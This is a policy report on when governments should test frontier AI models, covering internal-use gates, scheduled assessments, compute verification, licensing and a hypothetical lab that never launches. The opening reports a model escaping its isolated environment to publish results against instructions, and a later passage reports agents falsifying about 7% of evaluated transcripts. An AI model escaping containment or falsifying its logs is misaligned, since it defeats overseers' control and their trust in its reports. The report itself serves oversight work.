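Some problems appear only when staff give a model real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group inside the company used it under monitoring. In one evaluation, the company told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment, then published the results on a public website, following the benchmark's general instructions. Other people had copied its method before OpenAI could withdraw the post.

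OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of failure. The company paused access and built new tests based on those failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

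OpenAI concludes that limited use should come before wide use, since no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. That is persuasive, and it weakens the case for testing only once, before anyone uses the model. This model might well have passed such a test. Government testers would learn more by returning after a few weeks of restricted use, when there are real failures to study and the company can still limit access. But this does not justify skipping the early test, because even a few users can cause a serious accident.

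### OpenAI's gate for Astra

OpenAI now has a private version of this trigger. According to OpenAI's launch system card, Astra had to pass the alignment tests mentioned earlier and go through a period of restricted use before it became widely available to staff as a coding agent.

OpenAI's descriptions differ on when the gate applies. *Safety overview* (2026) puts it "before internal use", while Lehane and the more detailed part of the system card put it before *broader* use. The later timing is more likely, since it leaves room for the restricted period. None of these descriptions specifies a pass mark, how long the restricted period lasts or who makes the decision.

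OpenAI also changed how staff respond to alerts. Under the rules in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff on call had let the evaluation continue after an alert.

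As a public safeguard, OpenAI's gate has the same weakness as the companies' own milestones, because the company chooses the tests, judges the results and can change the rules. A government could keep the same two stages but require companies to give notice when restricted use begins, and have outsiders check the results before access widens.

Other published rules are less strict. Under the policies described earlier, Google, Anthropic and the signatories of the EU's Code of Practice can all let staff use a model before they finish a full assessment.

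### Testing by the calendar

First use happens once, but the model and its permissions keep changing afterwards. In their paper on internal use, Kwon and Casper count this among the gaps in current regulation, because a one-time assessment goes out of date as an internal system changes. Testing on a fixed schedule would keep the assessment current.

OpenAI itself has asked for something like this. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint for federal law that it published in June, concedes that tests triggered by deployment "alone may not provide governments with sufficient visibility" into how abilities develop. It proposes three kinds of check:

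- CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a launch, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead.
- An independent auditor would check each year whether a large developer was complying with its safety obligations.
- Outside organizations certified by CAISI would periodically assess developers above set capability thresholds, and would report their findings to CAISI.

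The periodic assessments would initially focus on security, internal monitoring, highly capable models in internal use, and AI systems that help build better ones. The blueprint doesn't specify how often the assessments should happen or where the capability thresholds should be. Capability thresholds would also have the same problem as milestones, whereas a threshold based on compute or spending would avoid it.

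The blueprint also asks companies to report critical incidents "involving deployed models". This would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in a month later, unless "deployed" includes a prototype under evaluation. OpenAI has since shifted its position, with Lehane calling in September for companies to promptly notify organizations when a model breaks into their systems during development or evaluation.

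How much regular assessments add depends on the interval between them. In the example above, 85 days pass between the small team's first access and the launch. If assessment dates are unrelated to the company's plans, the chance that one falls in that period is about 23% for yearly assessments, 47% for six-monthly and 93% for quarterly. A yearly schedule would usually miss the period of internal use before a launch, but it would still cover a model that stayed inside the company for years.

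A company that knows the date of a visit could also delay giving staff a new model until the assessors have left, or show the assessors a weaker one. The best remedy is to require the company to keep a copy of every major model it has used since the last visit, and to let the assessors choose which to test. A few visits at short notice would also help.

Frequent assessments need a lot of people. If ten developers were each assessed every quarter, and each assessment occupied five testers for a month, the work would require about 17 people full time, more than half of CAISI's staff of roughly 30. OpenAI proposes having private organizations do most of the work. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than five times its reported funding.

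### Disclosing how AI builds AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes regular testing and reporting. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) defines deployment to include internal use, so a developer's duties would not depend on a public launch. The proposal would cover companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

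Under ARI's proposal, each company would report to the government every quarter on how far it had automated its own AI research. If this changed materially between reports, the company would have to file again within four business days. ARI borrowed this arrangement from American securities law, under which listed companies publish quarterly accounts and promptly disclose major events.

The reports would rely on figures that an inspector could check, especially the share of computing devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that humans reviewed. A company's own estimate of how many researcher-hours AI had replaced would only supplement these figures. Suppose a laboratory's autonomous work rose from 20% to 45% of its research computing in one quarter, while the share of AI output that humans reviewed fell from 30% to 5%. Officials would have good reason to visit, even if no benchmark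 score had changed.

A company would also have to show that human oversight was real. Among other things, ARI asks whether people can and do intervene before the AI's output enters other research, and whether the output arrives slowly enough for a supervisor to check it properly. These questions are useful because a company could truthfully report that a human approved every experiment even if one employee was approving hundreds a day.

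Part of the case for these filings is that experts disagree about what automation is doing. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that some observers see the beginning of a self-improvement loop, while others see more ordinary tools in work that humans still direct. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that much of the best evidence stays inside the companies. ARI argues that the government should start collecting it now, because human oversight shrinks as automation grows.

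Under ARI's proposal, government teams would test models on a schedule, in addition to relying on reports. A standing group of examiners would inspect each company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. An incident or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination. Private assessors could take over some of this work later, but the government would always do part of it.

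The proposal was still attracting attention in October. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, linked it to a task force under Jay Clayton that was shaping the government's relationship with developers. IFP also wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research.

### The cost to research

Developers can reasonably object that testing before internal use would interrupt their work. OpenAI says its new controls brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Besides the training pauses described earlier, many Astra projects were still on hold in mid-August. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute used by the work it covers.

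Most of that went to making research safe after an accident, and a company with very capable models would need those protections whether or not the government tested anything. Testing can be much less disruptive if limited use continues in the meantime. In the example run, a small team could use the model in an isolated environment from day 105 while testers worked until day 130. Most staff would get access on day 150 as planned, and only the permission to act on company systems would be delayed, by 15 days.

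The burden would be much heavier if every new checkpoint counted as a new model, since a laboratory may produce dozens. The rule would need to specify how much a model's abilities or permissions must grow to trigger another round of testing. OpenAI's blueprint calls for similar thresholds for new versions of launched models.

Accidents can also happen when outsiders run the tests. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during cyber tests that two outside partners ran with reduced safeguards.

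### Where training ends and use begins

A harder objection is that companies no longer finish training a model before using it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex, which was in use before it was finished because its early versions helped the team improve the training of later ones. During reinforcement learning, a model may also run code and use tools thousands of times before any employee uses it for work.

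A law can avoid much of this problem by basing its trigger on what the model can access instead of why the company is running it. OpenAI's monitoring rules already work this way. For any model at least as capable as Sol, they cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, and for Astra they cover every use with tools. The start of tool use would be a good time to require the company to isolate the model and notify the government, but it would be too early for a full government test because the model may still be changing quickly.

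Another reply is to attach the duty to the company. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends choosing developers for review instead of individual models, since a system's abilities come from a combination of models, surrounding software and computing power. Officials would then not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. They would still need to choose what to test on each visit, but they could ask for the most capable system in use that day.

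### Reports without tests

Some proposals would produce regular documents but little direct knowledge of the models. The internal-use summaries in California's law are an example because the company writes them from its own assessments. ARI's quarterly filings would be better because inspectors could check the figures. The company would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for truthful disclosures or for correcting honest mistakes.

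Even an honest report can contain only what the company noticed and thought important. OpenAI's staff saw the June 27 alert and decided to let the evaluation run. If the company had filed a quarterly report three days later, it might have omitted the alert or described it as a minor matter that staff had resolved.

Officials therefore need access to the underlying records, and METR's investigation suggests that a short visit is not enough. OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then had them back twice, partly to give them a more complete set of transcripts. The records may also be wrong. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run different commands. An assessor who runs the model on machines whose logs the model cannot alter does not have to rely on the company's reports or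 the agents' account of what they did.

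## What follows when a trigger is reached: proof, access, tests and powers to stop

A trigger is useful only if the government finds out that a developer has reached it and can then act. At present, officials learn this almost entirely from developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' self-reported compute figures. None had an independent technical way to check whether a figure was right or whether a company had left out a training run.

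### Who could confirm the report

Besides the developer's own report, officials could use outside auditors, employees who speak up, and the records of cloud and data-center operators. The table shows what each could contribute. It omits fixed dates, which need no proof.

| Trigger | Developer's report | Cloud and data-center records | Outside auditors | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | A calculated total | Chip-hours, which give an upper limit | Training logs to compare with the total | News of an unreported run |
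| Checkpoint | How much training each copy has had | Almost nothing | Training logs and saved copies | News of a skipped test |
| Capability milestone | Test results | Nothing | The same tests, run again | News of a hidden result |
| First internal use | Date, users and permissions | At most, a rise in computing | Access logs | Who uses the model, and for what |

Compute is the easiest to trace, because cloud companies' billing and operating records already show the chip type, hours used and power drawn. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as usable today. The 100-day run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP described earlier would appear as about 209 million chip-hours. At full speed, H100-class chips would perform about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. To claim that the run stayed below 10^26 FLOP, the developer would have to say that its chips ran at only 13% of their peak speed, a third of the 40% assumed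 earlier.

A bill for chip-hours doesn't show whether the customer ran one large job or hundreds of small experiments. Software can recognize AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer could also split a training run among several cloud companies. Ansari describes a proposal in which each company would keep a running total of a customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold, but someone would still have to add up the totals from different companies.

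The gap is larger for developers that own their chips, such as Google and Meta, because they keep most of the records of their training runs themselves. Outsiders can measure a data center's power use, but they can't tell from that alone whether it is running AI training or a climate simulation.

Secure meters inside the chips would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a different check, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work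 it is doing.

None of this helps with a capability milestone, because the only evidence may be a test score that a dozen employees have seen. To confirm the score, testers need the checkpoint that produced it. A developer could give officials a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint, a short code that is calculated from the file but doesn't reveal the weights. Testers could later use the fingerprint to confirm that they had the right copy, but not that it was the company's best checkpoint.

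Auditors inside a company can look for training runs the company hasn't disclosed. Brundage and colleagues want them to see how the company divides its computing, examine its training processes and interview staff. An auditor who can account for all the chips' time has good evidence that there is no hidden run. But the accounts have to be nearly complete, because the 100-day run would use only about 5% of the chips at a company with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, which is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025.

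Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and consider the top two unfeasible for now. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Companies also have too much say over who checks them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run or on outside assessors that companies choose.

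Employees may know things that appear in no record, such as whether managers split a run on purpose to stay below a threshold. Their reports usually help officials decide where to look but don't settle the matter. Employees also need to know when the law protects them. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's blueprint ties its whistleblower provisions to "severe risk" without defining the term, so an employee would have to guess whether a disclosure qualified.

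### From a notice to a license

Once officials know that a trigger has been reached, the law could require anything from filing a short form to halting training. The table lists the possible consequences from weakest to strongest.

| Consequence | What it means for the developer | Real or proposed instance |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | It reports that the event has happened or will happen | The EU's two-week duty above 10^25 FLOP |
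| Documents | It hands over plans, records or test results | The AI Office's information requests since August 2026 |
| Access | It lets officials use or examine the model | Up to 30 days of voluntary access under Executive Order 14409 |
| Government test | It cooperates while officials test the model | The Hawley-Blumenthal bill; evaluations under Article 92 of the EU AI Act |
| Recommendation | It receives proposed changes but can refuse them | CAISI's role in OpenAI's blueprint |
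| Temporary halt | It stops training or use for a limited time | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act |
| Permission | It waits for approval before training starts or continues | Belfield's proposal for approving large runs |

Access for one agency doesn't necessarily help another. IFP notes that CISA still could not use Mythos weeks after its release. An access rule should therefore name the agencies that get access and the tests they intend to run.

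A recommendation can still matter if someone is held accountable for ignoring it. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, an outside assessor that verified an inadequately protected model can keep its license if it shows that it found the problem, that it recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer failed to make the fix. This would give assessors a strong reason to put their warnings in writing and give officials a record to act on.

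### The American halt of June 2026

The United States has already restricted a leading developer's models without using any of the triggers described so far. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that on June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. The department said it could reimpose the restrictions.

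Anthropic disabled both models in response to the order. It said the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, but called these weaknesses minor and common to other models. The government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export-control law as the most likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a license for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had sent such letters to chip exporters before, but the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

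CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, but the results had little apparent influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Without a published standard, outsiders could not judge whether the halt was justified or what would end it. The order also did not bar American employees from using the models, so it would have been a poor way to stop dangerous internal use.

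Several proposals would write a power to stop models into law. A bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would place a duty of care on AI companies. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further by permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet department to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

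### Proposals to license training runs

When a regulator is slow or uncertain, training continues if officials only have a power to halt it, but stops if the developer needs a license to proceed.

Belfield expects licensing to develop gradually. Companies would first notify the government of large runs, and later have to submit a safety case before starting one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe. Nuclear plant operators already write them. For a training run, it would cover the model's expected abilities and risks, the security of its weights and the plan for testing it. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run, as regulators already approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Officials could halt runs that companies had failed to report, and governments could deny large numbers of advanced chips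 to companies that refused to take part.

The workload could be manageable, since Belfield expects only a few companies to attempt runs of this size, once or twice a year each. These companies already make detailed plans and run internal checks before spending so much money. A license also offers protection that a later test can't, because a government that waits for the test may discover poor security only after a thief has copied the weights.

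But a regulator would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, using the kind of forecasts that Anthropic found it could not make with confidence. The first approval should therefore mainly cover what officials can inspect on the first day, such as security, isolation and the testing plan. Further approvals could depend on checkpoints. For example, a regulator could approve the 100-day run only up to 10^26 FLOP, which the run reaches on day 33. If a test takes three weeks, testers would need a checkpoint by day 12, when the model has been trained with about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The decision to let training pass 10^26 FLOP would then rest on tests of a model with little more than a third of that compute, unless training paused for a later test.

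Belfield's case also assumes that progress depends on ever larger training runs. He says licensing would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or companies could spread training across many sites. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is a serious problem for a licensing threshold at that level. A lower threshold would cover more of them but also bring many more applications.

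In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines caps on training compute, built into the chips, with chip registries and export controls. They reject tests for dangerous abilities as the main trigger because testers can't test for dangers they haven't thought of. They would instead use broad ability tests to adjust the compute limit as algorithms improve. This could help the limit keep up with progress, but the hardware is years away, and developers could move work to chips without the caps in the meantime.

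### How many tests governments could run

If five developers each submit four checkpoints a year, and each test takes a team three weeks, the 20 tests will take 60 team-weeks. A team that works 45 weeks a year can complete 15 tests, so the government needs two teams. With five people on each team, the ten testers would cost $3.5 million a year at IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, not including computing.

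Testing everything with one team would be affordable, but biology, cyber attack, loss of control and automated research call for different experts. If each subject took its own team three weeks per checkpoint, the same 20 checkpoints would need 240 team-weeks. That would take six teams, or 30 people, and cost about $10.5 million a year. CAISI has roughly 30 staff in total. Its regular funding is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A temporary loan brought its total to about $15 million this year.

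The table estimates what each agency could do if half its relevant staff ran tests full time in teams of five. The figure for UK AISI is based on Transformer's report that the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. A full test covers all four subjects.

| Agency | Relevant staff | Teams | Single-subject tests a year | Full tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About 30 | 3 | 45 | 11 |
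| UK AISI | About 90 | 9 | 135 | 34 |
| AI Office | About 40 | 4 | 60 | 15 |

CAISI's record suggests these estimates are too high. If its 40 or so evaluations up to May 2026 all came after its first agreements with developers in August 2024, it averaged about 23 a year, or half the estimate for single-subject tests. It also does other work, including recent assessments, listed by NIST, of Chinese models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. Halving every estimate would leave CAISI with five or six full tests a year, UK AISI with about 17 and the AI Office with about seven. None could cover all 20 checkpoints alone, but together they could. CAISI and UK AISI have done some joint work, but sharing everything would require developers and governments to agree on who sees what.

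CAISI's funding may increase. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, and a House bill would authorize $20 million. FedScoop reports that Jay Obernolte proposed raising the figure to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. By the rough estimate above, checkpoint tests alone would cost about $10 million a year in staff, or about $20 million at CAISI's past pace. IFP estimates that monitoring AI progress and running evaluations would cost $13.7 million, as part of an $84 million budget.

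More money won't immediately produce tests that nobody has designed. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or self-improvement. IFP expects many tests to last for years once built. That looks optimistic for cyber attack tests, since OpenAI had to build a new one after Astra scored 100% on an existing one. An agency would have to keep some of its best people designing tests, even when models were waiting to be tested.

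### When the testers run out of time

An agency with enough testers for the year can still run short in a given month. If each test takes a full team 21 days, and three developers submit models in the same week to an agency with two full teams, the third model waits three weeks. Under a 30-day limit, that leaves nine days to test it.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft of Executive Order 14409 allowed 90 days of government access and that some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14. If a test takes three weeks, 14 days is too short to finish one. Ninety days would have left time for the company to fix a problem and for testers to check the fix.

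Any compulsory test also needs a rule for what happens if testers miss the deadline. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from an agency that is slow, short of money or hostile to them, and it gives testers a reason to finish. Delay is a real risk because CAISI has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned. Companies also can't plan a launch or the next stage of training if a test might last indefinitely.

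The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a test binds developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. A government could make the requirement meaningless by cutting the agency's staff, without changing the law. A developer could also gain by submitting its model when testers were busiest, or by being slow to provide working access. The institute contrasts this with Anthropic's proposal to let the government block or reverse a launch if a model fails its tests. But that power alone doesn't settle what happens to a model whose testing is unfinished.

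The alternative is to make the developer wait until testing is finished. A backlog at the agency doesn't make a model any safer, and a company that has to wait has good reasons to provide access promptly and support more funding for the agency. It can use its chips for other work in the meantime. But a long wait could help less careful competitors, and officials could use delays to punish a company without having to justify a halt.

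Whether a company should by default wait for test results depends on how easily it can reverse the next step. It can usually continue a training run while a late checkpoint is being tested, as long as the weights are secure and the model is isolated, because it can still pause when the results arrive. Waiting makes more sense before the company lets a model act on its systems, and the most sense before it publishes the weights, because it can't take them back.

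A law could also avoid the worst results of either rule. The testing period could start only when testers have a working model and the necessary documents. If they needed longer, the agency could extend the deadline once, say by 30 days, but it would have to give written reasons, which the developer could challenge in court. Once the deadline passed, the developer could proceed while testing continued, and officials could still stop the model if the results were bad.

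## What each trigger would reveal about a laboratory that never ships

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) does not plan to release a product before it builds superintelligence. By November 14, 2026, 29 months after its founding, it had released no model, paper or public demonstration, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026). SSI has disclosed too little for outsiders to work out when each trigger would apply to it, but a hypothetical laboratory with known figures can stand in for it.

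### What SSI has disclosed

SSI says on its website that it plans to advance its models' abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to avoid the distraction of product cycles.

Ilya Sutskever, who became chief executive in mid-2025, has since sounded less sure of this plan. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in November 2025 whether SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe." He liked that the plan kept SSI out of day-to-day competition, but he gave two reasons it might change: superintelligence might take a long time to build, and the world benefits from seeing powerful AI in use. He also expected the release to be gradual under any plan. The company still described itself as having "one goal and one product" in a joint announcement with Nvidia in July 2026, so it has not formally changed course.

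SSI raised its first $1 billion in September 2024, according to SSI's *Updates* (2025). Sutskever put the total at $3 billion in the Patel interview. By July 2026 the total was more than $7 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Much of the increase probably came from Nvidia, which did not disclose the size of its investment, but Bloomberg put it at $5 billion, according to Verdict. SSI has just over 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

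NVIDIA (2026) announced that access to its new Vera Rubin systems will increase SSI's computing "by an order of magnitude", or about tenfold. Neither company said how much computing SSI had before. Google Cloud had already agreed in April 2025 to supply SSI with Google's own AI chips, according to Wikipedia's *Safe Superintelligence Inc*. If SSI uses both suppliers, neither can see SSI's total computing.

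In 2025, SSI's home page and updates page contained no safety framework, capability milestones or mention of outside testing. SSI also isn't among the twelve developers that METR lists as having safety frameworks, or the five with publicly announced CAISI agreements. None of this rules out private contact with government testers.

### What outsiders have to infer

Fortune (2025) reported that SSI had no revenue in February 2025. SSI has launched no product since, so it probably still has no revenue, but its accounts are private.

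Nobody outside the company knows whether SSI has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, though it could afford to. A run of that size would cost about $140 million, assuming $2 an hour for an H100-class chip and the 40% utilization used earlier, and SSI had raised $3 billion by late 2025. But Sutskever told Patel that proving a new idea doesn't require the largest computers, so SSI may have had no reason to try. In July he said the company now had research "worthy of scaling up".

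Rumors about SSI have been unreliable. Globes reported that in August 2026 Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said the company would launch a language model within days. According to FutureSearch, no launch followed then or after similar rumors in October. Globes also reported speculation that SSI's model can update its own weights as it reads, instead of staying fixed after training. Sutskever has said he considers continual learning important, but SSI has not confirmed that it has such a model.

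FutureSearch gives an 8% chance that SSI will release or announce anything in 2026, and a 42% chance that it will have made nothing public by the end of 2028. A government that waits for SSI to launch something could wait years. Nvidia, by contrast, says it got "rare access" to SSI's research before investing.

### Every trigger applied to one laboratory

Suppose an American company has 60 employees, no revenue and no outside users. It spends $3 billion evenly over three years. In the third year it trains one model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, in the same 100-day run used in earlier examples. The company approves the run 60 days before training begins. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $420 million, or one-seventh of the budget. A small research team starts using the model on day 105, and on day 115 the company gives the model permission to act on company systems. The company never launches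 it.

The table assumes that each trigger applies to every company that trains such a model, whatever its revenue and launch plans, and that the company cooperates.

| Trigger | When it takes effect | Who would know | What the government learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Never | Nobody | Nothing | Everything about the model |
| Planned compute above 10^25 FLOP | Day −60, with notice due by day −46 | The company; its chip supplier would see a large order | A very large run is coming, and roughly when | The training method and the model's abilities |
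| Checkpoints at fourfold steps, and at the end of pre-training | Days 3, 13, 53 and 100 | The company | How the model's abilities grow during training | What post-training and tools will add |
| Capability milestone | Whenever a test first shows it, or never | The staff who run the test | The model has a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that nobody tested well |
| First internal use | Day 105 for the team, day 115 for permission to act | Staff and anyone who can read the access logs | Who uses the model, for what, and what it can reach | Accidents during training |
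| Fixed interval, such as every quarter | On the next set date | The company and the government | What the best current system can do, and how staff use it | Changes between visits, and any model the company conceals |
| Serious incident | Only if something goes wrong | The company, and perhaps a victim | What happened, as far as the company understands it | Dangers that have not yet caused an incident |

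**Launch.** If a laboratory never launches its model, a government test triggered by launch never happens, and the public also loses other evidence about the model. Independent researchers can't run benchmarks on it, customers can't report failures, and Epoch AI can't estimate its training compute from benchmark scores. The company also has no launch date that depends on finishing the tests. A government could restore some of the pressure to finish them by requiring results before the company gives the model wider permissions internally.

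The **planned compute** trigger gives the earliest warning of the run, 151 days before the small team starts using the model. Officials could use the time to inspect security, agree on a testing schedule and assign testers. They could also ask the company's cloud or chip supplier whether the company's order fits the plan. But they would not know whether the run was an ordinary language model or an attempt at something new, unless the notice had to say which.

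**Checkpoints.** The test on day 53 is the first that could be both thorough and useful. If it takes 30 days, results arrive on day 83, about three weeks before anyone on the research team uses the model. By then, the model will have been trained with a little over 50% more compute than the copy the testers received. A research laboratory may never have trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, which would make testing easier. But it may also lack the tools that product companies build around their models, so testers might have to build them to see what the model can do.

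**Capability milestone.** A company without customers has less reason to test whether its model could help a criminal make a weapon, because no criminal can use it. It has strong reason to measure how well the model does AI research, because it wants the model for that work. Officials would therefore probably hear about an automated research milestone before a biology milestone, even if the model reached both on the same day. A rule requiring tests in every area would correct for this.

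**First internal use.** Rules that count users work especially badly in a company this small, where 20 people are a third of the staff. Whether the model has permission to act is a better test because it works the same way at a company of any size.

Under a fixed-interval trigger, a quarterly visit would come at most three months after the model entered use, and about six weeks after on average. Examiners could see research plans and failed experiments as well as the finished model. But the visits would burden the laboratory more than they would a large developer. Five testers staying for a month would be one for every 12 employees, and many of those employees would be among the few people able to answer the testers' questions.

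**Serious incident.** A report gives officials evidence of what the model did in practice, but only after the damage or near miss. The company also has to notice the incident. A skilled thief might copy the weights without leaving an obvious trace, and a 60-person company can't watch its systems as closely as one with a large security staff.

Employees could supply some of the information missing from every row, but their confidentiality is harder to protect in a small company. If only six people have seen a test result, managers can easily guess which of them reported it.

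### What current laws and proposals would require

The laboratory would escape most of these duties under current law, because the laws depend on launches or revenue. The proposals vary widely.

| Law or proposal | What decides the outcome | Result for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether it puts the model on the EU market, or plans to | No notice |
| California's SB 53 | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Must report a narrow class of incidents; sends no internal-use summaries |
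| New York's RAISE Act | Revenue over $500 million a year | No registration |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A revenue test similar to California's | No yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Revenue over $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, over 36 months | Must report incidents and obey emergency orders; sends no internal-use summaries |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Must hand over code, data and weights on request |
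| Executive Order 14409 | The developer's choice | Can ask for an assessment; the 30-day access period never starts |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal | At least 10^26 FLOP, and $100 million spent on training in the past year | Quarterly reports and scheduled government tests |

The European Commission asks companies to notify it only of models they plan to put on the EU market, so the laboratory's compute total would not by itself require notice. If the laboratory opened a Paris office and used the model to screen job applicants there, the EU AI Act might well apply. Using the model to design a more powerful successor probably wouldn't bring it under the Act, although that use matters far more for safety.

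California's law covers the laboratory, but not as a "large" developer, so the state can't fine it even for failing to report an incident. The laboratory could spend ten times as much without changing its legal position in California, New York or Illinois.

If a laboratory plans no release, the 30-day access period in Executive Order 14409 never starts, because it is counted back from the release date. But the order, as published in the Federal Register, also offers to assess models "under development", whether or not a release is planned. The laboratory could learn how its model performs on classified cyber tests that no private evaluator can offer. The NSA would learn that the model exists and how good it is at hacking, but only if the laboratory chose to request an assessment.

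The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no revenue test, so in principle it would give the government the most information. But the Department of Energy would first have to know that the model exists. A separate notice from the laboratory of how much compute it plans to use would solve that problem.

Anthropic's recommendations to governments would cover a developer above 10^25 FLOP that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This laboratory spends exactly $1 billion a year, so it would fall just short of the spending threshold. If it had spent more in its third year to pay for the large run, it would have qualified that year. A spending test over several years, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, is less sensitive to when the money is spent.

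### The FRONTIER Act's revenue test

The laboratory meets the FRONTIER Act's spending test after 12 months, when its total spending reaches $1 billion. The bill counts money spent on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, even if accountants treat it as a long-term investment, so buying chips for training should count. But because the laboratory has no revenue, it stays in the bill's lowest tier and avoids the duties of a large developer. A company that took in $60 million and spent $1 billion on AI over the same three years would have all of those duties, despite spending only a third as much as the laboratory.

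Most of the duties that would apply to the laboratory begin with an incident. The company would have to report it to the Under Secretary, and to alert law enforcement within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, members of the public could also report incidents confidentially, so employees could go directly to officials. Officials would have to review every report from a developer, but could choose whether to review reports from the public. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power would depend largely on the same reports.

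The bill doesn't define "gross revenues", so interest might count toward the $50 million line. If the laboratory raised its $3 billion at the start and spent it evenly, it would hold $1.5 billion on average. At 4% interest, that would earn about $180 million over three years, well over the line. Technology companies normally record interest as other income, separate from revenue, so the laboratory would have a good argument that it doesn't count, but a company's safety duties shouldn't depend on how it records interest.

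The bill adds together the revenue of companies under the same control, so a research laboratory inside a large technology company would meet the revenue threshold through its parent, while an independent laboratory doing the same work would not. A minority investment by a rich company like Nvidia would not normally bring the independent laboratory over the threshold, because the investor would not control it.

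The case for revenue tests is that they spare small companies, and that a company without customers can't have customers who misuse its model. But theft or loss of control can still happen at such a company, and the bill's other tests already protect small companies. At the price assumed above, any company over the compute threshold has done at least $140 million worth of training, and a large developer must have spent $1 billion in total.

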